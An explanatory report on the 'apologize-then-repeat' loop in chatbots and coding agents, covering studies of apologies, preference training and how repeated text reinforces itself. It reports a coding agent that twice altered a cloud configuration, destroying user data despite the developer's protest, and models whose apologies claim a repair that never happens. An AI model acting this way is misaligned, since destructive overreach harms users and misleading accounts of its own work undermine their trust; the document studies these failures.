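# Why language models apologize for an error and then repeat it

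## What counts as an apologize-then-repeat loop

In an apologize-then-repeat loop, a user points out an error made by a chatbot or coding assistant, the program agrees and usually apologizes, and its next attempt contains the same error. These programs run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. In February 2026, Mala Bhargava, who writes on personal technology for the Indian newspaper Mint, called the "error loop" one of the most common problems in working with a chatbot. Researchers have mostly studied parts of the pattern, under several names.

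An apologize-then-repeat loop has three parts. First, a user or a program that ran the model's output sends a valid correction, a message that rightly identifies an error in an earlier output. Second, the model gives an acknowledgement, meaning it accepts the correction in words, with or without an apology. Third, the model repeats the error in a later attempt within the same conversation. The loop lacks a revision, meaning a change to the part of the output that the correction was about. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores acknowledgement and revision separately.

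This definition applies whatever the cause of the repeated error. A model might copy its earlier attempt or work out the same wrong answer again, and the two look the same to the user.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A user asks an assistant to add an appointment to a calendar, and the assistant writes the command `create_event(date='March 5')`. The user replies that the calendar only accepts dates in the form 2026-03-05. The assistant apologizes, promises to use that format, and then writes the same command again.

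The example is invented but plausible. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, describes how to generate synthetic examples of bad conversations. In one type of failure, the assistant keeps an earlier entity or parameter despite a correction, sometimes after acknowledging the interruption. The paper calls such failures common in deployed systems but gives no count.

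### What happens when a user corrects a model

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds to any text. When the user complains about the date, the weights stay as they were. What changes is the transcript, which is all the text that the model receives before it writes its next reply. The program around the model, called the harness, adds the complaint at the end and passes the whole transcript to the model again, with the original request and the failed command still in it. (Most systems store intermediate results so as not to repeat the computation. This saves time and leaves the prediction essentially as it was.)

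The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token and appends it to the transcript, and the model computes again with that token included. The apology and the second command are both generated this way. When the model generates the second command, it predicts from text that includes its apology but also the first command. The model cannot take back a token once it is in the transcript, which the blog post *Strange Habits of LLMs* (deeptanshu, 2026) compares to speaking with no backspace.

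There are two common ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same transcript gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one with a probability of 0.3 comes up about three times in ten.

The same correction can appear to do nothing under greedy decoding and to work some of the time under sampling, even when the model's probabilities are identical. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after `create_event(date='` the model at first gives "March" a probability of 0.95, and that the user's complaint lowers this to 0.60. Despite this large drop, under greedy decoding the assistant writes "March" again on every rerun, because it is still the most likely continuation. Under sampling, it writes "March" in about six reruns out of ten.

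Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, the log-probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes a very small number, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that follows a transcript $c$:

$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid c,\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

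A token that is certain has a log-probability of zero, and less likely tokens have more negative values. In the made-up case, the complaint lowers the log-probability of "March" from about −0.05 to about −0.51 (natural logarithms).

Attention is the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. It assigns each earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the prediction. When the assistant has written `create_event(date='` for the second time, attention can draw on the complaint, which contains the correctly formatted date 2026-03-05. It can also draw on the first command, where the same characters come just before the incorrectly formatted "March 5". Some attention components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token like this one and predict whatever followed it. Which of the two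 dates influences the prediction more is an empirical question.

### Near cases

Without a rule for what counts as "the same error", almost any second failure would qualify. One workable rule is that an error is the same if the user could send the identical correction again. If the assistant's second command is `create_event(date='5 March')`, the user's complaint about the format still applies word for word, so the assistant has repeated the error in a different form. If the second command is `create_event(date='2026-05-03')`, the format is right but the assistant has swapped the month and day, which is a new error and not a loop.

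Experiments have recorded models repeating an error in different words, which a search for identical text would miss. *Seq@K* (2026), an evaluation in which models receive feedback after each attempt, describes a case in which a 20-year-old on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan. The grading rules required the model to refuse explicitly because of the user's gender. The model reworded its refusal in each revision but still gave the netball team as the reason, so it failed the same criterion on all five attempts.

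New errors are common enough to distort a count of repeated errors that includes them. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) had users question a model's answer in three ways and sorted the replies into correct, "incorrect-new" and "incorrect-old". With one of the three phrasings, Claude's correction rate dropped to 13%, while newly incorrect answers rose to 38.6%. Only the "incorrect-old" answers could belong to a loop as defined here. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes a less clear case, in which a model accepts a correction and later reintroduces "an equally problematic option". That option may not be the original error, so each instance would have to be judged by the rule about resending the correction.

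An exchange is not an apologize-then-repeat loop if the assistant was right and the user was wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly wrote 2026-03-05 from the start, and a mistaken user insisted on "March 5". If the assistant apologizes and writes 2026-03-05 again, the user will feel just as exasperated as in a real loop, but the assistant has not repeated an error. Anyone who classifies conversations therefore has to check the facts, because neither the user's tone nor the assistant's apology reliably shows that there was an error. Models give way to misinformed pressure and argument, according to the University of Arizona's *Study*. In AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologizes for advice to plant radishes too late in the season and explains the reasoning behind it, although it never gave that advice.

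In an apologize-then-repeat loop, the model must accept the correction before repeating the error. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells out "seventeen" and counts three e's. The user points out that there are four. The chatbot repeats "three", spells the word again, and, when finally asked whether it now agrees, answers that it is still three. (The chatbot said its underlying model was GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1.) The chatbot never accepted the valid correction, so this was an open disagreement. An apology for "the confusion" followed by the old claim also falls outside the definition, because it doesn't accept the correction. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that most apologetic replies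 to a user's disagreement keep the claim.

A model can repeat itself without a user's input between repetitions. In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?* on OpenAI's developer forum, lmccall posted a reply in which GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, was supposed to recommend several programming tools. It instead wrote the name "Repotoire" dozens of times, interspersed with remarks such as "stop looping" and "already used, so move on". In a similar reply that deeptanshu saw, ChatGPT made one mistake five times, with an "oops" in between. These outputs resemble the loop because the model seems to correct itself, but no one else corrects it, and everything happens within one reply.

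Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, have a related failure that *Wink* (2026) calls "infinite loops". One sign is that the agent runs the same or a similar command three or more times in a row. This doesn't require a correction or an apology, but the two kinds of loop can overlap because an error message can also serve as a correction. If the calendar software rejected "March 5" with an error message, and the agent acknowledged the message and sent "March 5" again, that would count under the definition used here.

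The last near case is an error that stops for the rest of the conversation but recurs in a new one. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested this with four models that had low refusal rates and had complied with prompts that, by the paper's standards, they should have refused. After criticism, the models acknowledged the harm and replied in line with the criticism for all 6,377 corrected outputs. When given the original prompts in new conversations, on the same day and again a week later, they complied at least 99% of the time. We should expect this when the weights are fixed and the transcript is empty. The exception is a product with a memory feature, where the harness carries notes from one conversation into the next.

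An error that returns in a new conversation differs from the loop because the new transcript contains no failed attempt to copy and no correction to ignore. Some errors don't depend on the old transcript. In *Not One Belief* (2026), starting a fresh conversation fixed none of the 81 trivia items that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice.

### Reported cases

Bhargava's column in Mint contains the fullest popular account of such a loop. A friend of hers asked a chat assistant to transcribe a recorded meeting with several speakers. It kept replying that it was "still working on it". When he complained, it said that he was absolutely right, that it had gone down the wrong path and that it was now fixing things. He explained the task again and again, and 24 hours went by. A different assistant, possibly from another company, then did the job in five minutes.

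This was probably an apologize-then-repeat loop, but the story is second-hand and doesn't establish the cause. The repeated error was a failure to deliver anything, so the first assistant may simply have had no way to process the recording. The friend then started a new conversation with a different assistant, and either change could have solved the problem. Bhargava also quotes a chatbot that blamed "a bad error loop" for another mistake, in which it wrote about India's Union budget when she had asked for a report on the Nipah virus. The chatbot generated that explanation by predicting text, as it does any other answer, and had no record of its own computation to draw on.

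A better documented case comes from a coding agent's logs, excerpted in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A developer wanted login without passwords. The agent changed the cloud service's configuration, which replaced the database of user accounts, and the developer protested, with much swearing, that this had destroyed user data. Two turns later, the developer reported an error message showing that the agent's newest changes would have deleted the database again. The agent then admitted that it had just tried to modify the same configuration "AGAIN" and needed to stop touching it.

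This case clearly includes both a correction and a repeat, and the consequences were serious. Unlike in the calendar example, the acknowledgement in the published extract comes after the repeat. The extract omits the agent's reply to the first protest, so we can't tell whether the agent had already accepted the correction when it made the second attempt.

The same collection includes a case similar in form to the running example, but with a good outcome. An agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell (a program for typing commands) did not accept. After the developer passed on the error message, the agent acknowledged that PowerShell does not support `&&` and said it would run the commands separately. Tang and colleagues class the episode as resolved, so having a wrong format in the transcript does not always lead an agent to repeat it.

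### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have counted apologize-then-repeat loops in logs of real conversations, so their frequency is unknown. Several large studies come close to measuring it, but their counting methods don't capture these loops.

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. In the most common type, 38.33% of episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint, sometimes "even after repeated pushback". But they recorded each breakdown once, so an error that came back five times can count as one episode, as the repeated database changes above do. They could also see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. The agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% of those, or nearly 1,400 episodes. The remaining nine tenths of all episodes have no visible resolution, so they could include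 many loops or very few.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting interruptions. Its labels distinguish corrections, rejections and reports of failure. The 46% is a rough upper limit for loops that start with a user's complaint, and a very high one, because it includes first complaints about new errors and the labels don't link one complaint to the next.

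The evidence for ordinary chat is older. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. One of their labels covers messages in which the user says that a reply was wrong and how to correct it, which is how a loop begins, but they did not label whether the next reply made the same mistake. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected complete chat histories from 36 students, totalling 10,536 messages, and used a language model to give each message a single label. No single message can contain a whole loop, because a loop spans at least three messages (the error, the correction, and a reply that apologizes and repeats the error), or four if the apology and the new attempt are separate.

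Controlled tests at least confirm that discarded material can reappear in answers. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) gave ten models tasks in which the conversation either rejected a proposal or replaced an earlier requirement, then examined the answers that were wrong with this exchange but right without it. The rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 such errors, and the replaced requirement in 201 of 649. In tasks that involved commands, the check was for argument values, such as "March 5" in the calendar example. These figures are shares of errors under experimental conditions, so they don't show how often this happens in everyday use. The check also covered explanations and code comments, where a model may mention the old value without using it.

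## Why an apology does not show that the answer has changed

When the assistant in the calendar example apologizes and promises to use the right format, its second command does not exist yet. The apology therefore can't report a repair. At most it predicts one, and it may help to bring one about, since its words are in the transcript by the time the model generates the command. (A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, may already have drafted the new command there. In that case the apology could describe a change that exists in draft.)

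An apology and a corrected answer can each occur without the other. The assistant can apologize and resend "March 5", or it can send 2026-03-05 without mentioning the mistake, so only the command shows whether the correction worked.

### What an apology commits a speaker to

Someone who apologizes for a mistake admits making it and usually implies that they will try not to repeat it. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin treated apologizing as an act people perform by speaking, like promising or betting, and described several ways such acts can go wrong. An act of this kind is insincere if the speaker lacks the feelings or intentions it calls for, as when someone makes a promise without meaning to keep it. It is breached if the speaker later fails to act as it requires, so even a sincere promise is breached if the speaker forgets to keep it.

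Breach fits the calendar assistant better than insincerity does. In the transcript, the assistant promises to use the new format and then issues a command in the old one, which is enough to establish a breach. To show insincerity, we would need evidence of what the model intended when it apologized, if it intended anything, and the repeated command doesn't provide that.

Even "breach" may be too strong a word, because if a language model cannot take on commitments at all, it has none to breach. Its apology might then resemble what Austin called a misfire, where the speaker says the words but does not perform the act, as when someone without the authority to marry a couple conducts the wedding. Researchers can compare a model's words with its later output without settling whether it can take on commitments.

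Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, made such a comparison using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a smaller penalty by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The experimenters told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone and let each decide whether to apologize. They then showed both copies the apologies and asked each for its next move.

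The models differed greatly in how well an apology predicted cooperation. After being told that they had defected against a cooperating partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologized, and then cooperated about 96% and 99% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73% of the time when it apologized and 41% when it didn't. Mistral Large 3 cooperated after only 48% of its apologies. When both players had supposedly defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologized (about half the time) than if it didn't (94%).

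Ufeoshi and colleagues say they do not interpret these mismatches as deception or inner insincerity. They also point out that the models chose when to apologize, so the figures don't show that apologizing caused the next move. The game is also easier than most corrections in one respect, because a model only has to pick the other option to make amends, whereas an assistant that has made an error may not know the right answer.

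### Apologies that leave the claim in place

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study from September 2026, examined apologies in question answering. Fourteen models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, answered 210 questions in seven domains, including health, law and history. Each question asked for a fact, an explanation or advice. The researchers then challenged each answer with prewritten messages of six types, which disputed, for example, the claim itself, its sources or the model's right to give advice. Each type came in three strengths. In total, the study covered 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the fourteen models, labelled the replies.

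Of these replies, 32.7% contained an explicit apology. The original claim was kept in 58.7% of the apologetic replies and 68.1% of the others. An apology is thus only weak evidence of a change. Seeing one raises the estimated chance that the claim has changed in any way from 35%, the overall rate, to about 41%. The models replaced the original claim with a different one in only 1.5% of all replies.

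Models apologized more when the user was harsher, with the apology rate rising from 22.5% for mild challenges to 33.1% for medium and 42.4% for strong ones. The stronger versions made the same criticism in blunter words, such as "That's completely false" instead of "I don't think that's quite right". They gave the model no further reason to think it was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding rise in revised claims.

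These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept the claim in more than 85% of their apologetic replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped or changed the claim more often than they kept it.

Most of the challenged facts were true, so the 58.7% should not be read as a rate of failed corrections. The researchers used template challenges whether or not the answer was right. Two language models checked the 980 first answers to the factual questions and rated 95.5% and 96.6% of them correct, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with those ratings. A good assistant should keep a true claim when challenged. The fault in these replies is the apology, as in one that read "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The original answer had also been 1989, so there was no error to apologize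 for.

The check applies only to factual questions, which account for 630 of the 2,310 scenarios. Explanations and advice have no single right answer to check against. The study also doesn't show how models respond to valid corrections. If 4% of the first factual answers were wrong, about 350 of the 8,820 replies to factual challenges followed a justified complaint, but the study doesn't report those replies separately. Unlike the calendar user's message, those complaints would not have contained the right answer.

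The exact share of kept claims is also uncertain. The labelling model identified apologies almost as a human would, but it had trouble distinguishing kept claims from softened ones. Where two human annotators agreed on what had happened to the claim, the model matched them in only 44.9% of cases. Agreement rose to 85.2% when softened claims counted as kept and replaced claims as abandoned. Counting softened claims as kept can only raise the share of apologies after which the claim remains, so the labelling problem doesn't undermine the main result that many apologies come with no real change of position.

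### Acknowledgement and revision after a clarification

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, also from September 2026, each dialogue began with an ambiguous request that the user later clarified, so the model did have something to change. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant writes one for a board meeting. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a pitch to executives.

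The researchers generated 290 such tasks in writing, planning and coding, added some by hand, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model judged whether each reply acknowledged the clarification in words and, separately, whether it revised the output. The table below includes the gap between the two rates. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the possible share of replies that acknowledged the clarification but revised nothing, assuming both rates cover the same replies.

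| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Gap (points) | Acknowledged without revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 | 7.1% to 13.6% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 | 3.1% to 6.7% |
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 | 0% to 5.7% |

The range is needed because the gap is a difference between two overall rates. In coding, 13.6% of replies failed to revise the output, so at most 13.6% were empty acknowledgements. Another 6.5% figure covers replies with no acknowledgement, and even if all of those also failed to revise, at least 7.1% of replies acknowledged the clarification and left the output unchanged.

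These numbers count against the idea that a model's acknowledgement is always empty. In every kind of task, the models revised something in at least 86% of replies. In writing tasks, they revised more often than they acknowledged, so some revisions came without an acknowledgement. Across all tasks, the gap was +2.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lin and colleagues say that the mismatch is not universal.

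A model can change an answer without improving it, though. The researchers also scored each output for contamination, meaning how far it kept traces of the abandoned interpretation. In coding, a model might write that it understands the new requirement but keep the old function signature, the line that defines a function's name and inputs. Contamination averaged 0.213 in coding, 0.164 in planning and 0.149 in writing. The researchers suggest that an early assumption in code spreads into parts that depend on one another, so a local edit leaves much of it in place. In prose, it is easier to change one sentence without changing those around it.

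Another comparison gave the models the same information in two different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the clarified request in 50.0% of cases when the clarification came first and 42.8% when it came after the ambiguous request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, success fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the user's explicit constraints almost equally often in both orders (74.2% and 74.1%), so a reply can satisfy those constraints and still miss what the user wanted. Part of this order effect may have other causes, such as the weight that models give to recent text.

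It is unclear how far this applies to a model that apologizes and then repeats its error. The assistant's first interpretation was a reasonable guess at an ambiguous request, whereas "March 5" was wrong for that calendar. The experiments used two models from one company, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

### Why training might favour the apology

One possible explanation for empty apologies lies in how developers train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly tune it on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score $r$. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

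$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developers then adjust the chatbot's weights so its replies score higher. Anything raters consistently like tends to become more common, whether or not they set out to reward it.

Apologetic wording has an advantage in this process because raters see it at once, whereas they have to run a new command or know the calendar's rules to find out whether the command works. In a made-up example, an apology adds 1 point to a rater's opinion of a reply and a working repair adds 3, but raters check the command only one time in five. The repair then adds 0.6 points on average, less than the apology. Apologizing is also easier to learn because the same few phrases suit a complaint on almost any subject. A repair takes different knowledge each time, and even an explicit error message may have only a weak effect on the next attempt.

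This is a hypothesis, and the studies below support it only indirectly. A direct test would have raters score four replies to the same valid correction: one with an apology and a repaired answer, one with only the apology, one with only the repaired answer, and one with neither. The test would measure how much the apology and the repair each added to the score.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to choose among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot for factual errors, biased answers and invented information. They chose the explanatory ones most often. One participant wrote, "I like being able to see the AI recognize what mistake it made". Others objected to excuses or found the apology insincere. The preference for explanations is a little worrying, because they can be as unfounded as the "bad error loop" that a chatbot blamed in Bhargava's column.

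Other studies suggest that preference data can reward tone and agreement. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the replies that people preferred were slightly more positive and supportive than the rejected ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, other things being equal, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. Apologizing to a user who complains is one way to match those beliefs. But the preference model trained on such data also favoured truthful replies, and when the user's correction is valid, a repaired answer both agrees with the user and is truthful.

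Reward models can also score a response higher because of its phrasing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested sentences containing "rather than", a construction that some readers find irritating. All four reward models scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. An apology could raise a response's score in the same way, but the paper did not test apologies.

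The strongest evidence against the simple explanation that preference training teaches models to apologize comes from *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which measured which traits go with winning replies in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relation, being more factually correct scored 0.11, sounding more confident scored 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. If raters generally disliked admissions of weakness, preference training should make apologies rarer. However, the effects are small, and admitting uncertainty about a first answer differs from apologizing for an error the user has pointed out.

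Another, simpler explanation is that people often apologize when corrected, and a model trained to predict human text would learn this pattern before anyone rated its replies. Preference training might then strengthen the pattern or leave it in place.

### Apologies and continued use

Students who received more apologies from ChatGPT in one week tended to use it more in the next. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 36 chat histories, from December 2022 to January 2024, as *From Retrieval to Synthesis*. It counted 42 kinds of message for each student and week, and used the counts to predict the number of interactions in the following week. Apologies were the strongest positive predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in apologies (a typical amount of variation between weeks) was associated with about 31 more interactions the next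 week. Questions about applying a theory were the second strongest, with a coefficient of about 18. Messages expressing frustration predicted less use.

Ammari and colleagues attribute this to "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a broken exchange put right. In one example, ChatGPT judged three of four statements in a computing exercise to be true but gave the total as two. When the student pointed this out, ChatGPT apologized and changed the total to three. The student thanked it and moved on.

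The figures can't show that the apology itself brought students back, because a hard assignment could produce many errors, many apologies and heavy use of ChatGPT the following week. With 42 kinds of message and only 36 students, the size of any one coefficient is also uncertain. Apologies were not among the significant predictors in a second analysis, which looked at how many weeks students kept using ChatGPT.

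The count also includes apologies equally, whether or not they came with a fix. In one 91-turn conversation, a student tried to debug a program in assembly language, a notation close to a processor's own instructions. ChatGPT apologized in fifteen separate turns but never produced a working fix, and the student gave up. All fifteen apologies went into the count that predicts a return. A company that judged its chatbot by this count would reward apologies even when they came without a fix, and Ammari and colleagues advise against using the frequency of apologies as a design target.

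## How repeated text raises its own probability

When the calendar assistant makes its second attempt, the failed command is still in the transcript. A language model usually gives a passage a higher probability if the transcript already contains it, and the probability tends to rise with each additional copy. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. It could partly explain why models apologize for an error and then repeat it, but most experiments on it used plain repeated text, without a user, a correction or an apology.

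### The original measurements

Under greedy decoding, older language models often repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit. In one example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model continuing an encyclopedia article about a crater on the Moon kept repeating a sentence about the crater's location. People rarely write like this. In the Wikipedia articles the model was trained on, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

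Earlier researchers had noticed that such loops seemed to feed on themselves. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took a sentence, pasted it 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each token as it came up. For a sentence $s$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the average token probability after $n$ earlier copies is:

$$\mathrm{TP}(s^n)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p\big(x_l \mid \underbrace{s,\dots,s}_{n\ \text{copies}},\, x_1,\dots,x_{l-1}\big)$$

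For example, if the sentence is "I love oranges", the measure compares how likely "oranges" is after "I love" with how likely it is after "I love oranges. I love". With $n=0$, it gives the sentence's probability before any repetition.

This is an average over tokens, so it is much higher than the probability of the whole sentence. If every token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, sampling reproduces the sentence exactly only about 35% of the time. At 0.99 per token, that rises to about 90%. A small increase in an already high per-token probability can therefore make an exact copy far more likely.

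The model had 750 million weights, which is small by current standards. Xu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens in each set were more likely than they had been the first time. The average token probability then rose with $n$ until it levelled off. So did the share of tokens that had become more likely and were also the model's top choice, which is the token greedy decoding picks.

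The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Among five groups of Wikipedia sentences sorted by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. This helps explain why greedy decoding gets stuck, since it tends to write sentences with a high initial probability, and their probability rises most once they are in the transcript. The model also wrote the failed calendar command, so that command was probably fairly likely from the start.

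Sampling mostly prevented these loops. Under greedy decoding, 14.5% of the sentences in the model's continuations were duplicates. When the software instead drew each token at random from the 50 most likely ones, the figure was 0.25%.

Xu and colleagues also found that training could reverse self-reinforcement. They trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it whenever a copy was no less probable than the one before. After this training, the average token probability fell quickly as copies accumulated, and duplicates under greedy decoding dropped to 2.85%. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. This type of model can therefore avoid self-reinforcement, at least for whole sentences. The researchers left open why ordinary training produces the effect.

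### Larger models and smaller patterns

A year later, *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported the same effect in much larger models. In its best-known example, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1 in LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Yan, Xu and colleagues then tested eleven models with between 125 million and 65 billion weights. In all eleven, sentences became much more probable on average after ten copies.

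Xu and colleagues found that strings of random words reinforced themselves less than real sentences did. But in the larger models that Yan and colleagues tested, repetition raised the probability of even random strings from near zero to near 1. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the models and the amount of text they were trained on. If so, a large model can copy a passage even when it isn't plausible, such as a date in an odd format.

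The effect also occurs when only part of a sentence repeats. Yan and colleagues took random sentences, kept two tokens fixed, and replaced all the others with new random tokens in each copy. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repeats. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models, especially when the tokens were separated.

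The calendar assistant could therefore word its second attempt differently and still be more likely to repeat the old date. The new text would only need to share a few tokens with the old command, such as `date`. Several such matches can raise the probability of the same continuation or of competing ones, as when the transcript contains two different dates.

Models also rely on this effect to follow a format. In a multiple-choice test, Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B worked examples, then hid the questions and the contents of the options, leaving only the letters and the word "Answer:". The model was still about as likely to reply with one of the four letters. It became much less likely when they replaced the letters or the word "Answer:" with equivalents. Removing every tendency to copy from the transcript would therefore also damage a model's ability to follow a format.

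The same links can override the content of a question. In one example, LLaMA-65B had to classify financial news as positive or not. After repetitive examples that all had the answer "True", it answered "True" even for a report that newspaper revenue in Finland had fallen by 5%.

Yan and colleagues trace the effect to ordinary text. They counted words in a Wikipedia collection of 5.7 billion tokens and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of text, the more likely it was to appear again. An article that has mentioned oranges five times will probably mention them a sixth time, so a model that predicts text well has to learn this pattern. With greedy decoding, the model also follows the pattern in cases where no human writer would keep repeating.

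Researchers still disagree about whether the training text or the trained network better explains repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes the dispute. Some researchers trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were and found that repetitive training text went with repetitive output. Others point to the attention components that copy text. Establishing causes requires training new models, so these experiments cover few models and training methods. The two explanations are partly compatible, because one finding cited for the network explanation is that the amount of repetition in the training text determines whether the copying components form.

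Self-reinforcement also appears in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the previously unused word "purple" and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models repeated the word more when it had been inserted more times.

### How attention copies earlier text

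The best-known mechanism that could do this copying is the induction head, a type of attention head. A language model processes text in a series of layers. It represents each token in the transcript as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds information to that list. An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer.

Suppose that the assistant has again written `create_event(date='` and that the characters `='` form a single token. The copying could then go as follows.

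1. In an earlier layer, an attention head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "March" in the first command now carries the information "comes after `='`".
2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the end of the transcript, where the current token is also `='`. It gives most of its attention to earlier positions with the record "comes after `='`", and so to "March".
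3. The induction head then raises the score of the token at that position. "March" becomes more likely to come next.

This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, which fits the finding that large models also reinforce random strings. It also doesn't depend on whether the earlier command worked. The user's complaint contains the correct date, 2026-03-05, but the date follows the words "in the form" rather than `='`. This simple induction head would therefore not find it, although other attention heads can still use the complaint.

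In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) credited this mechanism with models' broader ability to pick up a task from examples in the transcript. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which recounts their work, the mechanism appears abruptly during training.

Other attention heads can work against copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that lowers a token's score when earlier layers have already given it a high score and it has appeared before in the text. In the calendar example, such a head could lower the growing score of "March".

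A little arithmetic shows how these contributions combine. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding an amount $b$ to the score of one token multiplies its odds by $e^b$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "March" would have a probability of 0.20 without copying, or odds of 1 to 4. If induction heads add 2 to its score, its odds rise about 7.4 times and its probability becomes 0.65. If copy suppression then subtracts 1 from the score, the probability falls to 0.40. We therefore can't tell whether a model will repeat itself just by finding an induction head in it, because the outcome depends on the sum of many contributions.

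### Different mechanisms behind the same repetition

A model can also repeat itself for reasons that have little to do with matching earlier text. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of producing identical output in Pythia, a family of open models. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had a model continue each one under greedy decoding. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases. They then prompted the model with two consecutive copies of each sequence it had repeated, without the original human text. The model continued the same cycle, this time because the pattern was already in its prompt.

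The output was the same both times, but the probabilities differed. After the human text, the model gave the repeating sequence a high probability from the start. After the bare copies, the probability started low and rose steeply over the first few cycles. In both cases it ended up close to 1, as expected from self-reinforcement.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head favoured the next token of the cycle over the most likely alternative. Two heads contributed to the cycle both after human text and after the bare copies, though after human text their contribution peaked only once the output contained about two copies. Another head contributed strongly only after human text, and a fourth only after the bare copies. After the bare copies, some heads favoured the alternative token instead, and these grew in number and strength with each repeat. After human text, no head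 significantly favoured the alternative.

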